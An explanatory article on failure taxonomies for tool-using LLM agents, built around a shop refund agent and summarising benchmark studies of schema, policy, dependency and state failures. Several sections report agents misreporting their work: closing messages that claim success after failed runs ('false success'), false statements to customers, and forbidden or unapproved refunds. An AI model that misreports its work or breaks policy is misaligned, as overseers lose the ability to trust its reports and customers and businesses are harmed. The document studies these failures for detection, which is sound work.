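# Failure taxonomies for LLM agents and the known-failure test sets built on them

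## Agents, traces and what counts as a failure

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. Companies use such agents to write software, do research and answer customers. The agents change things as they work, for example by editing files, canceling orders or paying out money. A failure taxonomy sorts the ways an agent's run can go wrong. A graded taxonomy starts from the happy path, where the agent does everything required of it, and moves through schema, policy, dependency, state and multi-step failures. Known-failure test sets, which build on such taxonomies, are collections of cases whose failure type and location the builder fixes in advance, so that anyone can check whether a monitoring method finds the failures.

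### How a tool-using agent works

A language model only produces text. To give it tools, a developer writes a definition of each one, with a name and a description. For the function tools described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the definition also includes a JSON schema, a machine-readable statement of the tool's arguments and their types. The model receives these definitions with the task. To use a tool, it emits a structured request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own; the application's code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. In the format set out in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each request has an identifier, a tool name and an input that conforms to the schema, and the application uses the identifier to match the result to the call. After receiving the result, the model makes another call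 or, if it treats the job as finished, writes a final message.

The loop produces a trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. It also leaves an environment state, which is the contents of the databases, files and services that the agent's calls read and change. The trace may not match that state, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its trace may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

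### A refund agent

Take a small online shop with a customer-support agent that has four tools. `get_order` takes an order number and returns the order record. `check_eligibility` takes an order number and returns whether the order qualifies for a refund, and up to what amount. `issue_refund` takes an order number, an amount in dollars (as a number) and a reason from a fixed list, and pays the money back. `send_email` takes a customer number and a text. The first two only read the environment; the other two change it. The shop's refund policy has four rules:

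1. Refund an order only within 30 days of delivery.
2. Call `check_eligibility` before every refund, and never refund more than the amount it returns.
3. Get a human's approval before refunds on one order total more than $200.
4. After every refund, email the customer a confirmation that states the amount.

On 12 March 2026, customer C-77 writes that the kettle in order A-1041 arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. The agent makes four calls.

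| Step | Call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order` | order_id: "A-1041" | customer_id: "C-77", item: "kettle", paid: 48.00, delivered: "2026-03-02", refunded: 0.00 |
| 2 | `check_eligibility` | order_id: "A-1041" | eligible: true, max_amount: 48.00 |
| 3 | `issue_refund` | order_id: "A-1041", amount: 48.00, reason: "damaged" | refund_id: "R-501", status: "processed" |
| 4 | `send_email` | customer_id: "C-77", body: "We have refunded $48.00 for order A-1041." | status: "sent" |

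It ends by telling the customer that the shop has refunded $48.00 and emailed a confirmation. The database has changed in three places.

| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order A-1041, amount refunded | 0.00 | 48.00 |
| Refunds for A-1041 | none | R-501, 48.00, "damaged" |
| Emails to C-77 | none | one, confirming $48.00 |

Every other record stays unchanged, as the task also requires. A run that refunded both the kettle and another order from the same customer would fail, even though all three rows above would look right.

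### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, which studies whether people can justifiably rely on a computing system, distinguished failures, errors and faults decades before LLMs existed. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error.

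Suppose the kettle arrived on 20 January, but a bug in the shop's delivery software recorded 2 March. The bug is the fault. The error is the wrong date, first in the order record and then in the text the agent reads. The failure is the refund at step 3, issued 51 days after delivery. If the kettle had instead arrived on 27 February, the record would still be wrong, but the refund would be correct because both dates fall within the 30-day window. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause a failure, because redundancy in the system catches them, the system never needs the bad part of its state, or something overwrites that part in time. So a fault in a run doesn't establish that the run failed.

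Whether something counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In the January case, the agent correctly applied the policy to the information it had, and the failure belongs to the shop's service as a whole. If an agent sends the amount as "forty-eight dollars", gets a rejection from `issue_refund` and succeeds on a retry with 48.00, the first call failed but the run didn't. Avižienis and colleagues treat systems as nested, so a component's failure is a fault for whatever contains it or depends on it, but that fault does not necessarily cause another failure. "The agent failed" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether it refers to a call, a run or the service around it.

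Agent testing mainly uses two terms, fault and failure. A fault is the defect, planted or natural, that starts a failure, and a failure is a departure from what was required in a call or a run. Every failure is therefore judged against a written requirement, which can itself be flawed. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a benchmark task as written because it found a loophole in an airline policy that got the customer a better solution.

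### Wrong outcomes and wrong paths

Many measurements of agent failure come from tau-bench (also written τ-bench), which the company Sierra launched in June 2024. An agent with tools and a written policy serves a customer played by another language model, in a retail or airline setting, and the score depends largely on whether the database ends up in the correct state. Its successor, tau2-bench (*τ²-Bench*; Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added a telecom setting in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions as well as take its own.

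A score based on the final database can detect failed outcomes but not a faulty path to a correct one. If step 2 is removed from the refund trace, the agent reads the order and pays out $48.00 without checking eligibility. This breaks rule 2, but the final database still matches the clean run row for row. The skipped check did no harm here because the order happened to qualify, but an agent with the same habit will sooner or later pay out on one that doesn't.

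Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such runs corrupt successes and tried to count them. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. Their method separates an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications, which yields four comparisons:

- what the agent told the customer against what the tools had returned;
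- what it said about the policy against the policy;
- what it did against the policy;
- what it claimed to have done against the calls it made.

Two other checks were whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions. The judge, GPT-5, received the policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript.

Between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral, airline) of the runs that tau-bench counted as successes failed at least one of the six checks. The ranking changed when these runs were no longer counted as successes. In retail, Mistral's success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.16 and Kimi's from 0.61 to 0.27, which put Kimi ahead.

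The 78% is easy to misread because the checks count a misquoted rule the same as a forbidden payment. In Cao and colleagues' breakdown of the airline runs, actions against policy made up only 24% of Mistral's violations and 35% of GPT-5's. Most of the rest were incorrect statements by the agents. Corrupt success looks common on this evidence, but the share of successes in which an agent did something forbidden must be well below the reported range.

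### Why the final message is poor evidence

In the opposite case, the outcome is wrong but the final message reports success. The model writes that message from the conversation so far, and nothing in the loop checks it against the database. If step 3 of the refund run had returned an error, the model could still have ended with the same sentence about $48.00.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success, and looked for it in 9,876 public tau2-bench runs by eight model families. The benchmark had marked 1,730 of the runs as failures, which Advani sorted by the wording of the agent's closing message. In 616 the agent claimed completion, in 753 it admitted that the task was not done or handed it over, and 361 fell in between. False success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail settings. Across models it ranged from 13% of failures for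 GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its reasoning text, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

These figures are shares of failures; 616 is about 6% of all runs. The sorting rule was also crude. It matched text patterns such as "successfully" or a refund followed by a dollar amount, so it could wrongly mark a run as a false success when the agent had truthfully reported one refund but failed at something else. People who read 100 of the runs marked as false success agreed with the label on 92.

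A second data set doesn't depend on how agents word their reports. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments, agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish. Advani found "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. That figure covers two of the four agent designs in the data and mostly older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani left out the other two designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome.

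In the telecom setting of tau2-bench, false success made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in that setting can check on the phone whether the data connection works. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but says that one setting with 15 cases can't establish it.

### Detectors, oracles and known answers

If closing messages are unreliable, finding failures requires a separate detector. A detector is any method for determining whether a call or a trace contains a failure, whether a rule, a trained classifier or an LLM judge. The failures it can find depend on the input it receives.

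A detector that sees only a single call to `issue_refund` can flag an amount that is text when the schema requires a number, but it cannot tell whether `check_eligibility` came first. A detector that sees the trace up to that call can check the order and still stop the payment. One that reads the finished trace can also compare the closing message with the calls, but only after the payment has gone through. Access to the environment lets a detector check whether refund R-501 exists, which no trace can guarantee.

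A benchmark comes with an expected final state for each task, but a shop's live database has no expected state to compare against.

Scoring a detector requires an oracle, a procedure that decides independently of the detector whether a run really failed. In tau2-bench, the oracle for telecom tasks is a set of functions that inspect the final state, for example whether the phone has service. The oracle for a refund agent has to check more than the final state, because a run can reach the right state by a faulty path. Anthropic sketches a grader for a similar support task that checks both the state (ticket resolved, refund processed) and a list of required calls, including an identity check and a refund of at most $100.

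Oracles can also be wrong. Cao and colleagues found tau-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate solutions, and runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act. Barres and colleagues reported a 40% error rate for the simulated customer in the retail setting, with 12% critical. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, which accompanied the release of the next version in March 2026, listed corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, including fixes to expected actions that outside audits had found to be wrong. A detector that disagrees with the oracle on such a task may be right.

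Three numbers measure how well a detector performs against an oracle. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of failure-free cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flags that fall on real failures.

A team that reviews only the runs its detector flags can measure precision but not recall, because recall requires a count of all the failures, including those nobody noticed. For example, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that their judge, GPT-5, had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 94–95% of them. That is good precision, but it leaves open how many corrupt successes the judge missed. People can count all the failures in a sample by reading every run, flagged or not. But if one run in 200 fails, reading a thousand runs yields about five failures, probably not of the kinds the team most wants to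 test. If the team creates the failures deliberately, it can choose their kinds and knows from the start how many there are.

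## Happy-path, schema and policy cases

To choose the kinds of failure in advance, a team needs definitions strict enough that two people would label the same case alike. Write a call as *c*, the written rules as *P*, and the role of the person the agent serves as *u* (a customer, say, or a shop manager). The first three classes are then:

- happy path: a run in which every requirement holds;
- schema failure: *c* does not fit the tool's interface;
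- policy failure: *c* fits the interface, but *P* forbids it for *u*.

The happy-path label applies to a whole run, while the schema and policy labels apply to single calls. The difference matters when an agent recovers from a mistake. The run in which the agent sends "forty-eight dollars" and then corrects it did not fail, but it isn't a happy-path case, because a detector would be right to flag the first call.

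### The happy path

"Every requirement holds" is true only if no call in the run is a schema or policy failure and the agent takes every required step in the required order. The database must also end as the task requires, with nothing else changed, and what the agent tells the customer must be true. The kettle run meets all these conditions.

A failure taxonomy needs happy-path cases to measure false alarms. A detector that flags every call will find every failure, and only happy-path cases will show that it also flags correct calls. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added small rule checks, which they call gates, that could block a tau2-bench airline agent's calls before they ran. The gate for baggage rules blocked 42 calls, 40 of which also appear in the benchmark's reference solutions. A test set containing only baggage violations would not have revealed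 these false alarms.

The clean cases also have to include unusual runs. If all of them follow the four steps of the kettle run, a detector that flags any departure from those steps will raise no false alarms in testing and many in the shop. Some correct variants are:

- the customer first gives the wrong order number, so the agent reads two orders;
- the customer decides to keep the kettle and accepts $20, so the agent refunds less than the maximum;
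- the customer writes on day 45, and the agent checks the order, explains the 30-day rule and refunds nothing.

Unusual wording can also cause false alarms. Some of the flags that Cao and colleagues rejected after reading them arose because the LLM judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims.

Sometimes the people who run a workflow have to decide whether an unusual path is correct. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes a test framework for Java agents, gives the example of a product request whose contract permits only a direct catalog lookup. An agent that searches the catalog first can return the right description and still break the contract. The test case records the workflow owner's decision on whether the extra search is acceptable. Without such a decision, a benchmark's scoring can be inconsistent. Cao and colleagues found tasks in which one part of the scoring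 accepted an alternative path while the database comparison penalized it.

Fewer runs meet every requirement as the list of requirements grows. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check traces against them. For the tau2-bench airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps. In one trace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet canceled a customer's two conflicting bookings and earned the benchmark's full reward. But AgentPex flagged four subjective or overly polite remarks, four messages that combined text with a tool call, and the agent's failure to re-read the bookings after canceling them.

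The agent's instructions forbid text alongside a tool call, so this run is not a happy-path case under the strict definition. The re-reading step, however, came from a plan that a language model predicted for the task, so skipping it is a failure only if someone required it beforehand.

### Right outcome, skipped check

A run that reaches the right outcome without a required check, such as the kettle run without step 2, is easy to mislabel as a happy-path case. A builder who labels runs by their final database state would put it among the clean controls, and every detector that caught the skipped check would lose points for a false alarm.

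*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls such runs near-misses or latent failures and measures how often they occur. In one of its examples, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date, and the database ends up correct only because the customer told the truth.

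Their method starts from ToolGuard, an earlier system that uses language models to turn a policy document into guard functions. These are short programs that check a data-changing call against the policy. For each data-changing call in a finished trace, the method works as follows:

1. Run the guard functions for that tool with the call's arguments.
2. When a guard needs a fact, such as the booking date, note which read-only tool it uses to get it.
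3. Search the earlier part of the trace for that read, or for any other read that returns the same fact.
4. If there is none, mark the call as a near-miss.

A call therefore counts as adequately informed if the agent's earlier reads supplied every fact the guards need. The near-miss rate is the share of runs that end in the correct database state but contain a call that was not adequately informed.

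Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of the 50 tasks in a hand-corrected version of the tau2-bench airline set. The near-miss rate ranged from 8% for Qwen2.5-72b to 17% for GPT5-chat. This is a share of all runs in which the agent called a data-changing tool, including failed runs, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of successful runs. Near-misses made up 4% to 8.5% of each model's 200 runs. Dividing those shares by each model's success rate gives about 7% to 16% of successful runs. These figures are well below the 27–78% that Cao and colleagues reported for corrupt successes, mainly because the near-miss metric covers only unread facts, not anything the agent says.

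The result depends heavily on step 3. One researcher labeled about 400 runs from two of the six agents by hand and found near-misses in 7% of each agent's runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex found every near-miss but also overlooked reads that were in the trace, and it would have put the rates at 17% and 20%. The team used Sonnet 4's code for all six agents, so the rates for the other four have no hand labels to check them against.

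The check agents skipped most often was whether a flight was available. The benchmark had no dedicated tool for this check, so the researchers added one, though they also accepted a flight search as equivalent. The metric doesn't measure whether an agent used what it read, so an agent that looked up the booking date and ignored it would pass.

### Schema failures

Detecting a schema failure requires only the call and the tool definitions. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) gives the test as a short algorithm. It rejects the call if the tool does not exist, an argument is undeclared, a required argument is missing, or a value is outside the declared type, list or range. Step 3 of the kettle run can fail in each of these ways.

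| Defect | Variant of step 3 |
|---|---|
| Unknown tool | `refund_order` instead of `issue_refund` |
| Undeclared field | `issue_refund` with an extra argument, override: true |
| Missing field | `issue_refund` without a reason |
| Wrong type | amount: "forty-eight dollars" |
| Invalid value | reason: "arrived cracked", which is not on the fixed list |

Even in these cases, the result depends on the validator. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) used Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a schema, in its default mode, which converts types where it can and ignores extra fields. In that mode, the second row of the table would pass, and so would an amount sent as the text "48.00". A builder therefore has to specify the validator and its settings along with the schema.

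Other taxonomies define schema errors differently. *AgentTrustCI* puts required arguments and permitted values under policy. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes invocation errors that the tool itself reports, so a refund for a nonexistent order "A-9999" could count, even though the mistake shows up only in the database. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists incorrect value types among errors of meaning. Rates of "schema errors" from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

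The tool definitions determine the label, so a few lines of code can serve as both detector and oracle. Iyer acknowledges that a perfect score for such a checker is true by definition, and that neither the checker nor the labels would reveal a mistake in the tool definitions.

How often schema failures occur depends on how the model produces its calls. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke bad calls, once through an interface that enforces the supplied schema and once with the model writing the call as free JSON text. The models invented 34 tools in free JSON but only 3 through the schema-enforcing interface, and those 3 came from two small open-weight models. In free JSON, every model produced faulty calls, at rates from 13% to 57%. Because the prompts were adversarial, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

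Verma studied a related setting, structured output rather than tool calls. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions in three stages, with the schema for each stage written into the prompt. After a failed validation, the model received the error message and could try up to three more times. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of those failures, and without it the failure rate was 9.3%. With retries, 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages.

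In 60.5% of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in a markdown code fence, which is formatting for display. Text that exceeded a length limit made up 23.4%, and values that broke a required pattern 11.2%. No failure was mainly due to a missing field or a wrong type.

Removing the fence fixed only 48.0% of the fenced outputs. The others had a second violation that was missing from the original error message, usually text that was too long. A test case built from a real output may therefore contain two failures even if it is labeled with one.

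A schema can also cause failures by being too strict. Verma rechecked 178 stored outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 against a version of the schema with higher length limits, and failures fell from 28 to 10.

Human readers are unreliable judges of this class. In a blind check, Verma's labels agreed with the automatic classifier's on 69 of 100 failures. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, the validator had recorded text over the limit, but Verma could not confirm this by reading.

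Missing fields do occur when tools have complicated interfaces. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a test of tool use on unfamiliar tasks, MiniMax-M2 left out required arguments an average of 13.4 times per task at the highest difficulty, and GPT-5 did so 8.7 times per task at a lower one. The average never exceeded 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 or 1.1 for GPT-5.4.

IBM's *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger role for schema failures. It states that parsing errors, such as malformed JSON and missing fields, account for 38% of task failures in production deployments of CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system. *AgentFixer* gives neither the number of failures nor the counting method, and its own case study covers 24 AppWorld tasks. Parsing errors in CUGA can also occur in messages between its agents, outside any tool call. The 38% is best read as one company's report about one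 system, and it doesn't transfer to a single agent behind a schema-enforcing interface.

### A valid argument with the wrong meaning

Suppose the refund agent takes `amount` to be in cents and sends 4800 for the kettle. The call fits the schema, which requires a number, but the shop refunds a hundred times too much. This is a policy failure rather than a schema failure because it breaks rule 2, which caps the refund at the amount from `check_eligibility`.

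If the developer had added a maximum of 500 to the schema, the same call would have been a schema failure. The label therefore depends on both the call and the version of the tool definition.

A limit of that kind doesn't help if the agent refunds order A-1014, a real order from the same customer, instead of A-1041. Iyer makes the same point about calls that pair one tool's name with arguments meant for another. If those arguments happen to fit the named tool, a check based only on the tool definitions can't distinguish the call from a correct one, because the difference lies in what the agent was supposed to do. *MCPEvol-Bench* puts such errors in their own class, with swapped identities and wrong dates as examples.

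Detecting them requires checking the conversation. AgentPex has one evaluator that checks arguments against the schema and another that checks whether their values come from the conversation history. The second could flag 4800, because no earlier message or tool result contains that number. It could still miss A-1014 if the customer had mentioned both orders.

### Policy failures

Order A-1058 is for a $260 coffee machine that arrived broken on 5 March. The customer asks for a refund a week later. The agent reads the order, gets `eligible: true` and a maximum of 260.00 from `check_eligibility`, and calls `issue_refund` for 260.00 with the reason "damaged". Every argument is valid and the order qualifies, but the call is a policy failure because rule 3 requires a human to approve refunds above $200, and nobody did.

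The role *u* matters because a customer cannot approve their own refund. If a shop manager makes the same request through the agent, the identical call is allowed, provided the shop treats a manager's request as approval. The role does not appear in *c*, so a detector has to get it from elsewhere. Cao and colleagues store facts like this, such as whether a user has logged in, in a session state separate from the database.

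The definition covers only actions that break written rules, so it excludes breaches of unwritten norms and failures to act. For example, an agent that never sends the confirmation email breaks rule 4 without making a forbidden call, and graders can find that failure only by checking the whole run. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the rules require the agent to offer a freeze before it replaces a lost or stolen card. Graders could detect a skipped offer by reading the conversation alongside the log of tool calls.

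Whether a policy failure leaves a visible sign depends on the tool. Reddy and colleagues distinguish policy-permissive tools, which carry out any well-formed call, from self-enforcing tools, which first check the call against the rules. The shop's `issue_refund` is permissive, so it pays the $260 and returns "processed". A self-enforcing version would return an error without paying the refund, and the agent could then ask for approval.

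Some of the tools in tau2-bench's airline setting are deliberately permissive in this sense. When Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks, 78% of the failures they observed were silent wrong states, in which the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. This category also includes failures that aren't policy violations, such as forgetting to add a bag to a booking.

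The remedy was four gates, which are functions that take the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, and return "allow" or "reject" without calling a model or changing any data. One gate checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, one checks baggage rules, and one stops changes to the number of passengers. The fourth blocks changes to any record the agent has not yet read, a failure that is closer to a missing prerequisite than to a forbidden action. After a rejection, the agent sees the reason and can try something else.

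With the gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate.

The gates never fired in 24 of the 50 tasks, yet without them the agent failed 64 of its 120 runs on those tasks. Many failures therefore had causes that these four rules do not cover. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight hand-picked tasks with many violations of these rules, it was 30 points instead of 12.

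In a test with the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive. They ran each task five times but did not repeat the experiment, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Three tasks in which gates fired did worse than before. They also wrote the gates from the same policy that governs the test tasks, and held no tasks back. The better-supported finding is that in 43 of 250 runs, gpt-5.2 still attempted calls that the gates rejected.

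On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, a similar set of gates did not improve the success rate, which went from 62.5% to 57.8%. This difference could be due to chance.

### Policy or state

Some rules cannot be applied without the database. Rule 1 allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the call to `issue_refund` contains no delivery date. Suppose the order record correctly gives 20 January as the kettle's delivery date, and the agent refunds it on 12 March. If the agent had read that date, it knew what it needed to apply the rule and broke it anyway, which is a policy failure. If it relied on the customer's statement that the kettle had arrived last week, it acted on a false belief about the delivery date, which is better described as a state failure. The call and the final database are the same in both cases.

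In one airline task in Reddy and colleagues' study, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several settings with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the agent solved the task in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. Reddy and colleagues attribute the failures to errors about the state of the booking rather than ignorance of the rule. The gate that prevents these failures still enforces a policy rule, and it works because it reads the booking instead of relying on what the customer says.

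So the same run can get different labels depending on whether the label is based on the broken rule or the cause. A builder has to choose between the two before labeling any cases, and has to keep the full trace, because only the trace shows what the agent had read when it made the call.

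## Dependency, state and multi-step failures

The three remaining classes of failure depend, like the label of the late kettle refund, on information outside the call. Write *h* for the history before call *c*, meaning all messages, calls and results so far. Write *s* for the environment state at the moment *c* runs, and *t* for the whole trace. The classes are then:

- dependency failure: *c* needs an earlier step or value that *h* does not contain;
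- state failure: *c* conflicts with *s*, or *c* leaves *s* different from what the agent believes;
- multi-step failure: every call in *t* passes its local checks, but *t* as a whole breaks a requirement.

### Dependency failures

The kettle run without step 2 is a dependency failure. `issue_refund` requires a result from `check_eligibility`, but the history contains only the order record. Calling `check_eligibility` after the payment doesn't help, because *h* ends where *c* begins. A required step that runs too late is therefore missing when it is needed.

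The missing item can also be a value. For example, if a customer writes only that a kettle arrived cracked and the agent calls `get_order` with a made-up order number, the call fits the schema, but the number has no source in the history.

Suppose instead that the customer has two orders, and the agent checks the eligibility of A-1014 but refunds A-1041. The agent called the tools in the right order, so a check that compares only tool names would pass this run, even though the agent never confirmed that A-1041 was eligible. A dependency check therefore has to match arguments as well as names.

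Rule 2 of the shop's policy requires the eligibility check, so skipping it is also a policy failure. A builder who wants one label per case needs a rule for choosing between overlapping labels.

### Deriving dependency checks from a manual

Real manuals can contain hundreds of rules, and writing checks for them by hand is slow. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, generate the checks with a language model and use a logic solver to look for mistakes in them. Their program works as follows:

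1. It splits the manual into passages and links those that refer to each other.
2. GPT-5.4 reads a few of these passages and invents a task, including facts such as whether an item is in stock.
3. The model writes checks for the task. A check can require a call with certain arguments, forbid one, or constrain the order of two calls.
4. Separately, the model writes a "world model", which lists what must be true before each tool runs and what the tool changes.
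5. The solver searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model disagree. A language model proposes repairs, for at most five rounds.

One task was to supply a monitor from stock. The checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse picker, in either order. The solver found a trace that assigned the picker first, which the world model ruled out, so the program added the missing order check.

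In MANTRA's notation, the order check `after(issue_refund, check_eligibility)` matches the definition of a dependency failure. It requires an earlier eligibility check for every refund, so a run with no refund passes. `precedes(check_eligibility, issue_refund)` requires both calls to occur, so it would fail an agent that correctly explains the 30-day rule and refunds nothing. It also needs only one pair of calls in the right order, so it would pass a run that refunds, checks and refunds again, even though the first refund had no earlier check.

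Of 703 generated tasks, 285 passed both the solver and an inspection by hand. The same language model wrote the checks and the world model, so their agreement doesn't prove that either matches the manual. Anand and colleagues inspected the accepted tasks and found no case in which the model had made the same mistake in both.

### How often agents skip required calls

Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on each task and sorted the 10,895 checks that failed.

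| Reason the check failed | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call with matching arguments | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that an order check refers to | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted alternatives | 1% |

Missing calls account for about 76% of failed checks, and few failed checks come from wrong ordering alone. The tools that agents most often failed to call were nearly all lookups, such as reading an item's details or checking the inventory.

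The 76% counts failed checks, not failed runs, and one mistake can fail several checks. In one retail task, the customer wanted to swap an item in an order whose status no longer allowed changes. In all five attempts, two small models read the order and immediately modified it. Each skipped lookup failed a check, as did the forbidden modification. The figure also includes calls made with the wrong arguments and required calls that are not prerequisites for anything.

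The study tested small or inexpensive models, such as Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so it offers little evidence about how often the strongest models skip a lookup.

### When an outside service fails

Software engineers also use "dependency" for an outside service that a program relies on, and "dependency failure" for an outage of that service. Here, "dependency failure" means an error by the agent. If `check_eligibility` times out and the agent asks the customer to wait, only the service has failed. If the agent refunds the kettle without the result, it commits a dependency failure, triggered by the outage.

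The taxonomy in *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) separates planning failures, which include skipped prerequisites and steps taken too early, from execution failures, which include timeouts and error responses. In the 523 traces behind that taxonomy, missing steps made up 8% of failures, wrong order 5%, and tool or service failures 9%. MANTRA's 76% is higher largely because most of its checks test whether a particular call took place, so missing calls are most of what they can find.

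### State failures

Suppose a colleague at the shop refunds the kettle by hand while the agent is between steps 1 and 3. The agent has read the order and checked eligibility, so its history contains every input step 3 needs, but that history shows 0.00 refunded while the database shows 48.00. The call at step 3 conflicts with *s*, and the shop refunds the kettle twice.

The definition refers to what an agent believes, which nobody can observe directly. In practice, a builder can treat the agent's belief as whatever its tool results and own messages imply. An outdated read leads to a state failure only if a later call relies on the outdated value, because the read itself changes nothing.

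Many state failures begin when a tool's response doesn't match what the tool did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls a tool atomic if its response always accurately reports what changed. The paper describes four ways real tools fall short of this, each of which can lead to a second refund for the kettle.

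| Case | What happens | How the second refund comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The shop pays $48.00, but the response gets lost and the agent receives an error. | The agent assumes that nothing happened and calls `issue_refund` again. |
| Delayed visibility | After the error, the agent reads the order, but from a copy of the database that still shows 0.00 refunded. | The agent takes the old value as proof that the payment failed and tries again. |
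| Partial success | The money goes out, but `issue_refund` fails to update the order record. | Every later read shows 0.00, so the next agent to handle the complaint pays again. |
| Stale conflict | A colleague refunds the kettle after the agent has read the order. | The agent's own refund is the second one. |

In the study's version of the stale conflict, the tool notices the change and rejects the call. The shop's `issue_refund` is permissive and pays.

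Even a complete trace may not show whether the shop paid the refund twice. In the timeout case, the trace contains one call that ended in an error and one that succeeded. If the first request never reached the server, the retry was correct, but the trace would look the same except perhaps for the refund number. An evaluator can distinguish the two runs only by checking the database or the payment records.

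### Checking before a retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a simple remedy in a simulator. When a tool returns an unclear result, a wrapper around it checks whether the intended change has already happened and retries only if it hasn't. The retry carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeated request.

The experiment used one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks at three fault levels, with 25 runs for each combination of task, level and method. The agent activated a customer's account and sent a welcome message in one task, and recorded an invoice in the other.

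| Task | Fault level | Duplicate actions, plain retry | Duplicate actions, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

The paper reports the reduction as significant in all settings, but two of the six comparisons are not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622, both for customer activation). The plain-retry figures also don't show how an agent behaves by default, because the agent was instructed to retry without checking.

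A separate comparison on the activation task suggests that checking accounts for most of the benefit. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and duplicated actions in 20%. One that checked and then retried where necessary succeeded in about 72% and duplicated actions in 28%. Plain retry succeeded in 58% and duplicated actions in 42%.

Success scores can miss duplicate actions. At the high fault level, plain retry produced them in 76% of the invoice runs, yet 96% of those runs counted as successful.

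### No duplicate, but no answer

An idempotency key can prevent a repeated request from making a second payment, but the agent may still not know whether the first one went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separates these two problems experimentally. It studies the runtime, the program that carries out an agent's calls, rather than the model. Xu collected 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them under ten classes of fault, including crashes, lost responses and repeated requests.

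The experiment tested four runtime configurations. The simplest carried out every action, even unauthorised ones, and kept no lasting record. The full configuration blocked unauthorised actions, logged each action before sending it, and gave it a fixed identifier that the target system used to reject repeats. After a crash, it also queried the target to find out what had happened, a step called reconciliation. Three further versions each lacked one part of the full configuration. A separate log at the target provided the ground truth for judging outcomes. The experiment included 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

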